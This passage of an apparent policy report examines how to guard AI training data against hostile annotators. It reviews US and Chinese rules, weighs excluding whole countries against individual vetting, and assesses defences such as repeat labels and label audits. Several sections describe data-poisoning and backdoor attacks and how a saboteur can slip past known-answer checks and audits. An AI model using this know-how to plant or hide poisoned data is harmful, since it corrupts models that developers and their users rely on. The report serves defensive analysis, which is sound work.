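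It is unclear whether the Secretary has issued the wider guidance. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) revised the Pentagon's purchasing rules on supply-chain security in June 2026. It implements a ban on contracts for goods, services or technology with companies that the government lists as Chinese military companies. An annotation vendor on that list would lose its Pentagon work wherever its annotators lived, but the ban doesn't stop an unlisted vendor from employing people in China.

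In July the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War revised the rules again because Alibaba had challenged its place on the list in court. A court order temporarily suspends the restriction on companies that share a lobbyist with Alibaba. For all other purposes, contracting officers must still treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company. Under section 1532, that makes Alibaba part of the wider group, so guidance from the Secretary could also bar contractors from using its Qwen models. Neither memo lists section 1532 among the laws it implements.

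Section 1532 bans models, including DeepSeek's, according to which company developed them, regardless of who labelled the training data. It therefore permits an American company's model even if people in Beijing supplied all the labels. The section affects annotators only when they label data under a Pentagon contract, because the company doing the work can't let them use DeepSeek to draft their answers.

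Keeping a suspect model out of government systems partly protects against slanted values, planted behaviour and leaks, whatever their cause. But the ban probably doesn't cover a model that an American company trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek didn't develop the new model. The section also bans "successor" AI from DeepSeek, but Freshfields warns that it's unclear how broadly to interpret this word.

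The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025 but not yet enacted, would extend this approach to civilian agencies. A council of federal officials would list AI developed by companies tied to foreign adversaries, and agencies would have to stop using it, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Like section 1532, the bill would restrict models based on their developer, so changing a model's annotators would not affect whether agencies could use it.

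### Sensitive data about Americans

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, comes much closer to restricting annotation by country. It took effect in April 2025, and duties to investigate business partners and carry out audits followed that October. It aims to stop hostile governments from getting sensitive data about Americans through ordinary business deals. These include vendor agreements, in which someone provides goods or services, such as annotation, for payment.

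As issued, the rule names six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The defence act's equivalent term, "covered nation", includes only four of them. The rule applies once the data covers more than a certain number of Americans within 12 months:

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images | 1,000 people |
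| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Certain combinations of identifiers, such as official identity numbers and device addresses | 100,000 people |

Some data connected with the US government has no minimum.

Suppose a developer wants a vendor in Shenzhen to label chest X-rays from 12,000 American patients. This exceeds the threshold for health data. Sending the same vendor two batches of 6,000 in the same year would also exceed it, because the rule adds them together. The thresholds apply to anonymised data too, so the rule would still cover the X-rays if the developer removed the patients' names.

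The developer could still go ahead if it met security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These have to prevent people covered by the rule from seeing data that they could link to an identifiable person. Removing or masking details can help meet the requirements, provided the vendor can't reverse it. However, the rule generally prohibits selling data like these X-rays to buyers it covers, such as a Chinese company.

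The rule covers foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern. It also covers foreigners elsewhere who work for that country's government or for a company covered by the rule, including any company at least half owned by owners in a country of concern. It doesn't cover people merely because they are Chinese citizens. Anyone in the United States, including a Chinese citizen, counts as a "US person" under the rule.

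American citizens count as US persons wherever they live. A developer could therefore hire an American living in Shanghai to label the X-rays without triggering the rule, unless the work went through a company that the rule covers. The risk of seizure by Chinese officers would remain, because it depends on the annotator's location rather than citizenship.

The rule protects the people described in the data, not the AI developer's secrets. A rubric for grading computer code contains no sensitive personal data, so the rule doesn't stop a developer from sending it to an annotator in Beijing. The rule also doesn't address what annotators do to the labels.

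### Citizenship and clearances

Export controls can apply to annotators who never leave the United States. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people granted asylum are exempt.

An employer might need a licence before an annotator on a work visa checks a model's answers against controlled designs for chip-making equipment, even if the annotator works in a secure office beside American colleagues. Most annotation doesn't involve controlled technology, so most foreign annotators can work without a licence.

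On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this kind of restriction to AI models themselves, imposing a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States until the department lifted it on 30 June. The order applied to the models and not to the making of their training data, but an annotator living in the United States on a visa who had to use either model would presumably have needed a licence, even if they worked for an American company.

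Military and intelligence agencies set stricter rules for classified material. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, announced a data-labelling programme worth about $700 million. Anyone who labels classified images needs a security clearance, which the government normally grants only to US citizens. Investigators also check an applicant's foreign contacts, debts and criminal record.

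Of these rules, the security clearance requirement comes closest to testing allegiance, because investigators examine each individual. It mainly protects secrets, but rejecting someone who works for a foreign government also keeps out a potential saboteur. Clearances have little to do with values, though cultural differences matter less for labelling tanks in satellite photographs than for rating jokes.

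The same annotator can therefore be acceptable under one rule and not under another. In the table, "restricted" means that the employer would need a licence or special security measures, assuming that the task contains the kind of material each rule protects:

| Annotator | Justice Department's data rule | Export controls | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Restricted | Restricted | Excluded |
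| American citizen in Shanghai | Not restricted | Restricted | Eligible for a clearance, but couldn't work from home |
| Chinese citizen in California on a work visa | Not restricted | Restricted | Almost always excluded |
| Chinese citizen in Toronto on a work permit, employed by a Canadian vendor | Normally not restricted | Restricted | Almost always excluded |

### Data poisoning in the defence act

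Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act is the clearest reference to sabotage in the American rules. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. According to Freshfields, the framework must address supply chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as tampering and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* also lists workforce risks.

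This language is broad enough to cover annotators. The standards could treat annotation vendors as part of the supply chain, and might require them to check identities, have several people label each item, or record who entered each label. The standards might also leave vendors out. The provisions that Freshfields quotes set no requirements for annotators' nationality or location.

It is now less certain how the framework will be written into contracts. Congress told the Pentagon to build the framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. In January 2026 Freshfields predicted that the Pentagon was unlikely to abandon the certification programme and would extend it to AI.

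On 13 July 2026, however, the Pentagon's chief information officer suspended the programme's second phase, which was due to begin in November and would have required many more contractors to have outside assessors certify their security. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War told contracting officers to remove the affected requirements from new and existing contracts. Officials may still ask contractors to assess themselves, and the basic security standards still apply. The suspension doesn't repeal section 1513, but if the Pentagon attached poisoning standards to the programme as it now stands, vendors might largely be checking their own compliance.

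It is unconfirmed whether the defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains any provision on annotation.

### The government's AI purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, came closer than Congress to excluding foreign contributions to AI models, but it later retreated. Its rule is a standard clause for AI contracts, which it finished in September 2026 after two drafts.

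The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It required contractors to use only AI systems developed and produced in the United States. It also banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", which would have excluded suppliers from Britain and Japan as well as China.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the ban as including open-source data and research. On that reading, a model might have become ineligible because its developer had used a public dataset labelled at a foreign university. But the draft referred to "entities", so it probably wouldn't have covered freelancers in Kenya working for an American vendor, and it could have left out much of the foreign annotation behind American models.

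After criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June and asked for further comments. Pullin and colleagues explain that this draft would require contractors to "maximize the use of" models under American jurisdiction and control, but would allow incidental foreign components, such as published research, if these created no risk of foreign control.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It keeps the duty to maximise use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which changes the agency's purchasing policy without a full rulemaking. A formal process with public comment will follow, so the terms could change again. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add the clause in November to its main set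 of standing contracts with suppliers.

The final clause covers fewer contracts than either draft. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Subcontractors who help design, develop, deploy or run the model must follow the applicable terms only to the extent that they handle this data. Nvidia, which develops models and so had a commercial interest in the outcome, had argued for this approach over the summer. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes an Nvidia executive who wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

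Whether the clause's terms apply to annotation work depends on whether the work involves government data. Suppose someone in Nairobi ranked answers for a chatbot last year, and a US government agency buys the chatbot this year. The contractor doesn't have to pass the terms on to the annotation vendor, because the annotator never saw government data. If a vendor later grades the chatbot's answers to civil servants' questions, the contractor must pass the terms on, because both the questions and the answers are government data.

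That second job would be hard to send abroad. MeriTalk reports that contractors must generally keep government data on agreed premises or in cloud services approved under a federal security programme, unless the contracting officer consents in writing. They may not use the data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly allows it. If an annotator leaked the data, the contractor would have to report the leak within 72 hours of discovering it. These terms limit annotators' access regardless of nationality.

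GSA's March draft would also have required "eyes off" procedures. Contractors could have let people review government data only when strictly necessary, and would have had to log each review and make the log visible to the government. Pullin and colleagues report that limits on human access remained in the June version. Such limits affect annotation more directly than a ban on foreign components, because annotators often have to read users' conversations.

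The clause also requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. This could reveal, for example, that a developer had tuned a chatbot to follow Chinese content rules. The June draft would have prohibited contractors from introducing ideological bias through training data or fine-tuning. The final version only requires them to make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

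Contractors don't have to pass the clause's terms on foreign control down the supply chain for fully open models, meaning those whose developers have published the design, parameters, code and training data. FedScoop notes that models with only their parameters published don't qualify. Many Chinese models are in this group. The distinction makes some sense for data poisoning, because outsiders can look for false labels only if they can see the training data.

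### A proposal to screen vendors' owners

Hovde's white paper, written in September 2025 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is unusual because it deals specifically with annotation. Hovde is concerned mainly with who owns and controls the vendors, and she identifies three risks:

- Foreign investors in American vendors could obtain valuable datasets and AI developers' trade secrets.
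- American developers could come to depend on vendors controlled by a competitor such as China, which could then poison data or cut off the supply.
- Vendors controlled by a competitor could dominate the world market, so that the United States lost sight of an important part of how other countries build AI.

The first risk concerns the access route. The second includes sabotage and embargoes, and an embargo wouldn't require anyone to enter a false label. The third concerns industrial power. None of them concerns annotators' honest judgements, and the paper doesn't propose a nationality test for individual annotators.

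Hovde proposes requiring foreign investors to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States before they buy into an American annotation vendor. The committee, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases and investments and can recommend that the president block them. Covering every vendor would require changing the committee's rules. Guidance might be enough for vendors whose data trains models in skills relevant to national security or critical infrastructure, because existing definitions may already include them.

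Reviewers would consider how sensitive the vendor's datasets are, whether its customers build the most advanced models, and whether the investor has ties to a competing country. Hovde argues that they should assess investments together because a series of small purchases could reveal a government's attempt to control one type of training data.

For foreign vendors that sell to American developers, Hovde suggests using the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains. The department can use these to prohibit deals involving technology from foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 when it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Hovde would use them only on vendors that a competitor controls, especially those supplying data for industry, infrastructure or national security.

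Hovde would let most other foreign vendors keep working for American developers if the vendors have more to gain from a good reputation than from serving their government, and if the United States does not depend on any one foreign supplier for a critical kind of data. If Indian vendors continue to grow, for example, she would rather the United States be a more important customer to them than China, because the United States could then press them to improve security and keep sensitive data from Beijing.

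The two powers would leave gaps. Investment screening wouldn't stop an American-owned vendor from hiring a spy as an annotator, and it wouldn't have prevented the theft of Mercor's data. It could stop a hostile owner from gaining access to all of a vendor's systems. Hovde's paper only makes recommendations, and nothing in this report shows that the government has adopted them.

### American vendors with Chinese customers

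The 2026 dispute over American vendors selling data to Chinese laboratories is about who buys the data rather than who annotates it, which is the usual concern. The annotators may be American and honest, but their work improves a foreign competitor's models. Rules about annotators' nationality wouldn't affect this trade.

Those who want restrictions can argue that an expert's rubric transfers skills that a Chinese laboratory would otherwise have to develop itself. The main argument against restrictions, made in Hovde's paper, is that if American vendors withdraw, Chinese ones may take over the market, and the United States will lose both influence and information. She calls for balancing the two dangers.

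According to Hovde, several American data vendors run labelling operations in China to serve customers there. The Chinese government offers cheap loans and office space, and it can legally require Chinese AI companies to use data processed in mainland China.

Hovde writes that much of this business falls outside the Commerce Department's existing authority. Export controls could apply if a dataset contained controlled technical knowledge, and she suggests that the department consider new controls on advanced software for managing training data. The Justice Department's rule would stop a vendor from selling a Chinese laboratory bulk health records about Americans, but not from selling it a rubric for slide presentations.

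AI developers have also set limits on who may buy from them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped offering its services to companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. A dataset vendor could adopt a similar rule without changing whom it hires.

### China's rules for annotators

China regulates annotators' work more directly than the United States does. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer these tools to the public to write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of the labels. The training must make annotators more aware of their duty to obey the law.

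The national cybersecurity standards committee spelled out these duties in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. It requires a company to:

- train annotators in the task's rules, the software, quality checks and data security;
- test them, let only those who pass do the work, and retrain and retest them at intervals;
- suspend or withdraw an annotator's approval when necessary;
- separate labelling from reviewing, so that nobody does both on the same task;
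- allow annotators enough time for each task.

At least one reviewer must approve every item labelled for safety. Companies may check other labels by sampling each batch, but they must discard the whole batch if the sample contains illegal content.

China's national standard on annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers the security of annotation software, the written rules, the annotators and checks on their work. The T marks it as a recommended standard, so companies that depart from it aren't automatically breaking the law. But they have a strong reason to comply, because they must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the committee's requirements guide that assessment.

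Separating labellers from reviewers makes sabotage harder, because a hostile annotator would have to get each false safety label past a reviewer or recruit the reviewer too. The rule works the same way whether the annotator is Chinese or foreign, and it also catches ordinary mistakes. NVIDIA's practice of comparing several people's labels serves a similar purpose without a separate reviewer.

The Chinese rules address values even more directly. TC260-003 lists 31 risks, and a company's instructions for safety labelling must cover all of them. Some concern discrimination and privacy, but the first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes content that could undermine the state or harm the country's image. A reviewer may therefore have to reject a label that approves a criticism of the Communist Party. This should reduce the effect of annotators' own opinions on how they label politically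 sensitive material.

None of the requirements above depends on the annotator's nationality. Hovde notes that Chinese companies may also have to keep the data in mainland China. In practice, this would limit the work mostly to people who live there.

### Vendors' lists of accepted countries

Annotators are more likely to encounter a country restriction in a company's application rules than in a law. The vendor DataAnnotation, for example, has limited applications to people in six English-speaking countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Prolific, which several of the research teams used to recruit participants, publishes a longer list of mainly wealthy countries. Eligibility generally depends on where a person lives, so a Nigerian citizen in Dublin may qualify while an equally skilled relative in Lagos doesn't.

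Vendors can also withdraw from a country with little warning. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya, where many people depended on it. Kenya isn't a country of concern under the Justice Department's rule or a covered nation under the defence act, so these laws don't explain the decision.

American sanctions generally prevent US companies from paying people in Iran or North Korea for work without permission from the Treasury Department. These sanctions are probably the closest thing in American law to a ban on annotators from particular countries. They are meant to put pressure on governments, not to protect AI models, so they apply to cleaners and translators as well as annotators, whatever the task contains.

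Other exclusions could have several causes. A vendor may need native speakers of a certain language, lack a reliable way to pay people in some countries, or have had trouble with rented accounts there. A customer may have asked for annotators in the United States for security reasons, or because its product is for Americans. Vendors rarely publish the reason, so a country's absence from a list isn't evidence that anyone considers its annotators a security risk.

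## Is country a good proxy for risk, and what else works?

An annotator's country is a poor guide to whether they are hostile, even if hostile annotators are much more common in some countries than in others. If a project excludes a country, almost everyone it turns away is likely to be innocent, and hostile people in other countries can still work on it. Excluding a country can still make sense for a small, sensitive project that can easily find other workers. For most annotation, checking every annotator in the same way covers more of the people who could do harm, though experiments show that none of these checks is reliable on its own.

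### The case for country rules

A background check can't remove the risk that a government will coerce people in its territory, because an honest annotator may pose no threat until officials pressure them. A rule based on where annotators live addresses that risk directly.

Sabotage is also hard to spot afterwards. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected training images for tampering. They missed more than 86% of the images that attackers had subtly altered but left correctly labelled. Because developers may not catch sabotage later, they have more reason to keep likely saboteurs out.

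Excluding a country can also be easy. A developer who needs people to grade Python code can find them in dozens of countries, so excluding one may require little more than a few weeks of recruiting.

American espionage records suggest that risk can differ sharply by country of birth. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 identified spies who operated in the United States between 1990 and 2019. The Cato Institute, the think tank that published the count, puts the rate for native-born Americans at about one identified spy per 13.1 million people a year. Another Cato article gives a rate of about one in 404,000 for people born in China, about 32 times the native-born rate.

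A brief search found no comparable figures for annotators, and these are an imperfect substitute. They include only the spies investigators identified, so closer scrutiny of Chinese immigrants would raise their recorded rate. They also describe people living in the United States, and the Chinese government may find it easier to recruit or threaten an annotator in China.

### Who a country rule misses

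A nationality test would miss many of the spies in the same records. Of the 1,485 spies, 583 were native-born Americans, more than three times the 184 from China. Since 276 people spied for China, at least a third of those 276 must have come from somewhere else.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a Defense Department study with a similar result. The study found that 65% of American spies since 1990 were native-born, two-thirds had volunteered, and 80% received no payment. However, they were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens with foreign ties, so background has some relevance.

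A hostile annotator can also get around a country restriction by renting an account registered in a permitted country, while honest people in restricted countries who report their real location lose the work.

Annotators who know certain languages or subjects are harder to replace than those who know Python. A developer that excludes everyone living in China can still hire Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, Singapore or California, but fewer of them will know current mainland slang or recognise a scam that is spreading on the mainland. Security work also needs people who read Chinese well, because only they can check a model's Chinese answers for state propaganda.

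The people excluded may lose much of their income despite having done nothing wrong, and they would struggle to appeal if they weren't told the reason. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises a similar concern about access to the most advanced AI models. It argues that a small group increasingly decides, on national security grounds, who may use them, partly on terms the public can't see.

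### Screening 100,000 annotators

Suppose 20 of 100,000 annotators are hostile, and one country supplies 5,000 of the annotators, including 10 of the hostile ones. One in 500 annotators there is hostile, compared with one in 9,500 elsewhere, so annotators from that country are 19 times as likely to be hostile.

Excluding the country removes those 10 hostile annotators and 4,990 innocent ones, so 99.8% of the people excluded are innocent, even though country is a strong predictor in this example. The other 10 hostile annotators remain, even if nobody lies about their location.

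From the developer's point of view, exclusion is worthwhile if

damage prevented per hostile person removed > cost per innocent person excluded × innocent people excluded / hostile people removed

Suppose that replacing each innocent annotator costs $2,000. The table shows how much damage each hostile annotator would have to cause, on average, for exclusion to pay. Each row after the first changes one assumption:

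| Assumption | Innocent people excluded | Hostile people removed | Damage needed per hostile person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4,990 | 10 | $1.0 million |
| The country supplies only 200 annotators, still including 10 hostile ones | 190 | 10 | $38,000 |
| The country supplies 18 of the 20 hostile annotators | 4,982 | 18 | $550,000 |
| Hostile people are no more common there than elsewhere | 4,999 | 1 | $10 million |
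| Eight of the country's 10 hostile annotators fake their location | 4,990 | 2 | $5.0 million |

Excluding a country is easiest to justify when it supplies few annotators but a large share of the hostile ones. The case is much weaker if hostile annotators lie about their location, and good checks on the work weaken it further. If those checks would stop nine attacks in ten, exclusion prevents only a tenth as much damage, and every figure in the last column should be ten times as high.

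The $2,000 covers only the developer's costs. The excluded workers lose their wages, and because the developer doesn't have to compensate them, it has less reason to avoid excluding them.

The benefit also depends on how many hostile people an attack needs and how likely each is to succeed. If one is enough, and each of the 20 independently has a 20% chance of success, removing 10 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds only from 99% to 89%. If each has a 1% chance, it falls from 18% to 10%. If the attack needs 15 people working together, removing 10 makes it impossible. Country rules therefore help most against attacks that usually fail or need a large group, and least against easy ones, such as leaking a document that every annotator receives.

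The example may greatly overstate how common hostile annotators are. If annotators were identified as spies at the same rate as Chinese-born people in the United States, a group of 5,000 would have one case about every 81 years. But that population includes children and people with no access to secrets, so the rate on a sensitive project could be much higher.

### Vetting individuals

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue for checking foreign staff according to the risk of their work instead of excluding them. Their paper is about employees of AI laboratories, not annotators. They see the greatest risk in jobs with access to powerful unreleased models, model weights, source code or evaluations. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon could reveal controlled information to the person running the test.

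Their essay, which Homeland Security Newswire republished, describes how a nationality rule can affect far more people than it targets. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

The US government already takes a risk-based approach to international research. NIST's *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (2025) includes a matrix for judging the risk of such research, and credits American leadership in science partly to the country welcoming foreign scientists.

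One objection to careful vetting is that it takes more staff than governments and companies provide. In *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, Sternstein (2026) reports that a watchdog criticised the Pentagon for having too few people to check the researchers it funds. The Pentagon is turning to AI, but experts warned that the software could misunderstand research partnerships and hide real espionage unless people make the final decision.

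Annotators would be harder to vet because there are so many of them. At four hours per person, checking the 30,000 professionals who work through Mercor each week would take 60 investigators about a year, and some of those professionals would have left by then. A developer could reduce the work by vetting only annotators who see unreleased models or sensitive evaluations.

Vetting also has to be accurate to do better than a country rule. In the example with 100,000 annotators, suppose vetting catches 80% of hostile people and wrongly rejects 1% of innocent ones. It would remove 16 hostile people and about 1,000 innocent ones, a much better result than excluding the country. If it caught only 20% and wrongly rejected 5%, it would remove four hostile people and about 5,000 innocent ones, which is worse than excluding the country. A brief search found no published figures on how accurately anyone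 vets annotators.

### Restricting suppliers instead of workers

A developer or government can also look at who controls a vendor, whatever its annotators' nationality, as Hovde proposes. She would restrict only vendors that a competitor controls, because American developers need the widest possible range of data and losing access to some regions could leave "blind spots" in their models. She considers this as dangerous as letting competitors control the market.

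Outsiders can't easily tell which vendors are independent, which weakens this plan. Even a vendor that values its reputation may give in if its government threatens it. The government could also approach one employee without the owners' knowledge. Ownership restrictions therefore need to come with checks on the work, even for vendors in friendly countries.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has objected to a different restriction, in which American politicians press data vendors to stop selling to Chinese laboratories. It argues that trade benefits both sides because American companies offer expert data, while Chinese ones offer cheap basic annotation and local language skills. It says ending this trade would raise everyone's costs, make American companies look unreliable and encourage China to become self-sufficient.

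The cost argument is partly persuasive, and it also applies to rules against Chinese annotators. But Global Times also claims that only market principles drive this trade. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hovde's point that Beijing can require Chinese companies to use data processed in mainland China.

Supporters of restrictions say that the sales give away expertise. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes a report by the advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy that calls for targeted limits on these sales and closer scrutiny of federal contractors with Chinese customers. Surge AI, for example, has worked for the US Air Force and Army and reportedly also supplies data to Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes that label.

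Neither side's argument shows that Chinese annotators are dangerous. Sales to Chinese customers also matter more to some vendors than to others. According to Townhall, AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese laboratories, while Chinese customers accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue.

### Checks that treat every annotator alike

In some industries, all companies must meet the same security standards. RAND, an American research organisation, studied such rules for nuclear power, chemicals and health care as possible models for AI laboratories. The bodies that created these rules believed that market forces alone wouldn't make companies secure enough. A similar standard for annotation could require several checks that don't depend on anyone's nationality.

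The simplest check is the known-answer question, an item whose correct label the developer knows, mixed in with ordinary tasks. If there are 50 such questions, an annotator who makes mistakes 5% of the time will get two or three wrong on average, while a careless one with a 20% error rate will get about ten wrong. But someone planting a backdoor may enter false labels only when a particular cue appears. If none of the known-answer questions contains that cue, the saboteur can score as well as an honest annotator.

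Preference tasks often have no correct answer to check against. *Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses this by showing people answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. The developer gives less weight to choices from users who often prefer the weaker model's answers, or removes those choices. This can identify people who click at random, but a saboteur could choose sensibly until a prompt they wanted to exploit appeared. It might also penalise honest people with unusual tastes.

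Random assignment stops annotators from choosing their own tasks, which makes it hard for accomplices to work on the same item. If three people label each item and the software picks them at random from the 100,000 annotators in the example, the chance that at least two of the 20 hostile annotators receive a given item is about one in 9 million. If annotators can pick tasks from a list, two accomplices can agree to pick the same one.

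A limit on each person's share of the data forces an attacker to recruit more people. If nobody may supply more than 0.1% of the labels, an attacker who needs 5% must control at least 50 annotators. For attacks that depend on a fixed number of bad examples, the limit should be a count rather than a percentage. If each person may supply at most 25 examples, an attacker who needs 250 bad ones must control at least ten people. These limits still require identity checks, since one person with ten rented accounts could supply all 250.

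Developers can also separate the people who write prompts from those who rate the answers. A prompt writer would then need an accomplice among the raters to carry out Rando and Tramèr's attack, and assigning prompts to raters at random would make it hard for that accomplice to receive the right one.

Provenance records show who wrote and labelled each item, when, and under which instructions. If a developer discovers a saboteur, it can use these records to find and remove everything that person contributed. The records can also reveal tampering inside a vendor if the developer receives its own copy of each label as the annotator submits it. However, they don't prove who was using an account, and they contain personal data that hackers could steal, as the Mercor breach showed.

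### When several people label the same item

Independent repeat labels are one of the strongest defences against a lone saboteur or an ordinary mistake. Suppose that there are two possible labels and each annotator independently enters the wrong one 5% of the time. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two people are wrong or all three are:

chance of a wrong majority = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

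Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. With five annotators it would fall to about 0.1%.

This only works if the errors are independent. Suppose that a compromised vendor deliberately enters the wrong label on selected items, while annotators elsewhere still make honest mistakes 5% of the time:

| Labels from the compromised vendor | Labels from elsewhere | Chance of a wrong majority on a selected item |
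|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |

If one vendor supplies all three labels, the vote doesn't protect against someone who controls that vendor's systems. Three vendors in the same country would be safer, unless they share a subcontractor or face the same pressure from their government. A developer could therefore spread each item's labels across vendors and legal systems without excluding anyone.

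Replacing two of the people with repeated answers from an AI judge wouldn't restore the protection. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested seven models on 250 items and found that each model's repeated judgements were strongly correlated in every setting tested. A model that gets an item wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so its repeated answers shouldn't count as independent votes.

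Voting can also erase honest minority views, because the calculation is the same whether 5% of people are mistaken or sincerely disagree. If 5% of annotators find a joke offensive, they will be the majority on a three-person panel 0.7% of the time. A view held by 20% will win about 10% of the time.

Filtering out individual annotators can change a dataset's values too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took two preference datasets and removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

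Ghafouri's team argues that inconsistent answers often aren't real preferences, so removing them may improve the data. But people working in a second language may also be less consistent, so a filter that ignores nationality could still remove more annotators from some countries than from others. A developer can safely settle questions of fact by a vote among independent annotators, but for questions of taste or harm, it makes more sense to discard an unusual rating only after another person has reviewed it.

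### How well label audits work

A label audit searches a finished dataset for suspicious items. One approach uses item response theory, which statisticians use in exam design to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. If strong models keep failing a question that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied this theory to the results of 114 models on seven sets of test questions and preference comparisons. Of the 200 labels it ranked as most suspicious, 95% were wrong. The causes included automatic labelling rules, ambiguous questions and mistakes copied from older datasets. This is a good result for finding ordinary errors, but it doesn't show how many wrong labels the audit missed or whether the audit would catch a saboteur.

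Experiments on deliberate sabotage have mostly used images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested an attack in which someone changes only labels, as a hostile annotator could. They put false labels on 3% of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Without a defence, the resulting model misclassified 94% to nearly 100% of the pictures containing the attacker's cue, depending on which two categories the attacker chose to confuse.

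The audit used a public image model that had not been trained on these labels. The audit compared each picture with the typical picture in every category and deleted those that fitted another category much better than their labelled one. When the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer, the audit deleted 6% of the data and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2%. For three pairs of more similar categories, such as dogs and cats, the attack still worked about 24% of the time.

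Using an independent image model mattered more than the choice of statistical test. When Dey and Islam ran a similar test using the sabotaged model's own internal representation of the pictures, it did hardly better than guessing for dogs and cats, because that model had already learned to treat the false labels as correct. Developers should therefore check labels with a model that wasn't trained on them.

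When an attacker knew how the audit worked and chose labels to evade it, the audit found only 1.4% of the false labels for dogs and cats. A cruder test found 58.5% of the same labels, but switching tests didn't reliably protect the final model. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a defence by retraining the model and measuring whether the attack still works.

Han and colleagues studied altered images with correct labels. Their method, SAGE, starts with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, then looks for similar ones. With 20 clean images and two poisoned ones, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average in one dataset. In a larger dataset, it found only about half of the poisoned images but still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. The developer must already have found at least two examples of the attack, which may be the hardest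 part.

Preference data is harder to audit because there may be no independent way to tell which answer someone should prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) studied comparisons used to train image generators. When set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the best statistical check caught at most 8.6% of poisoned ones, compared with the 5% that deleting pairs at random would have caught.

The results vary widely:

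| Test | Bad data | Share found | Clean items removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and Islam, trucks and deer | False labels | 90% | 5% of all removals |
| Dey and Islam, dogs and cats | False labels | 90% | 61% of all removals |
| Han and colleagues, smaller dataset | Altered images | At least 96% | 35% to 51% of all removals |
| Han and colleagues, larger dataset | Altered images | 50% | 33% of all removals |
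| *The Alignment Illusion* | Poisoned comparisons | At most 8.6% | 5% of all clean pairs |

The first two rows show the downside of setting Dey and Islam's audit to find 90% of the false labels when the attacker isn't trying to avoid it. Researchers tested the methods on different datasets and attacks, so the table can't show which is best. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on an audit to fix preference data from a vendor it can't otherwise check.

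### Auditing the trained model

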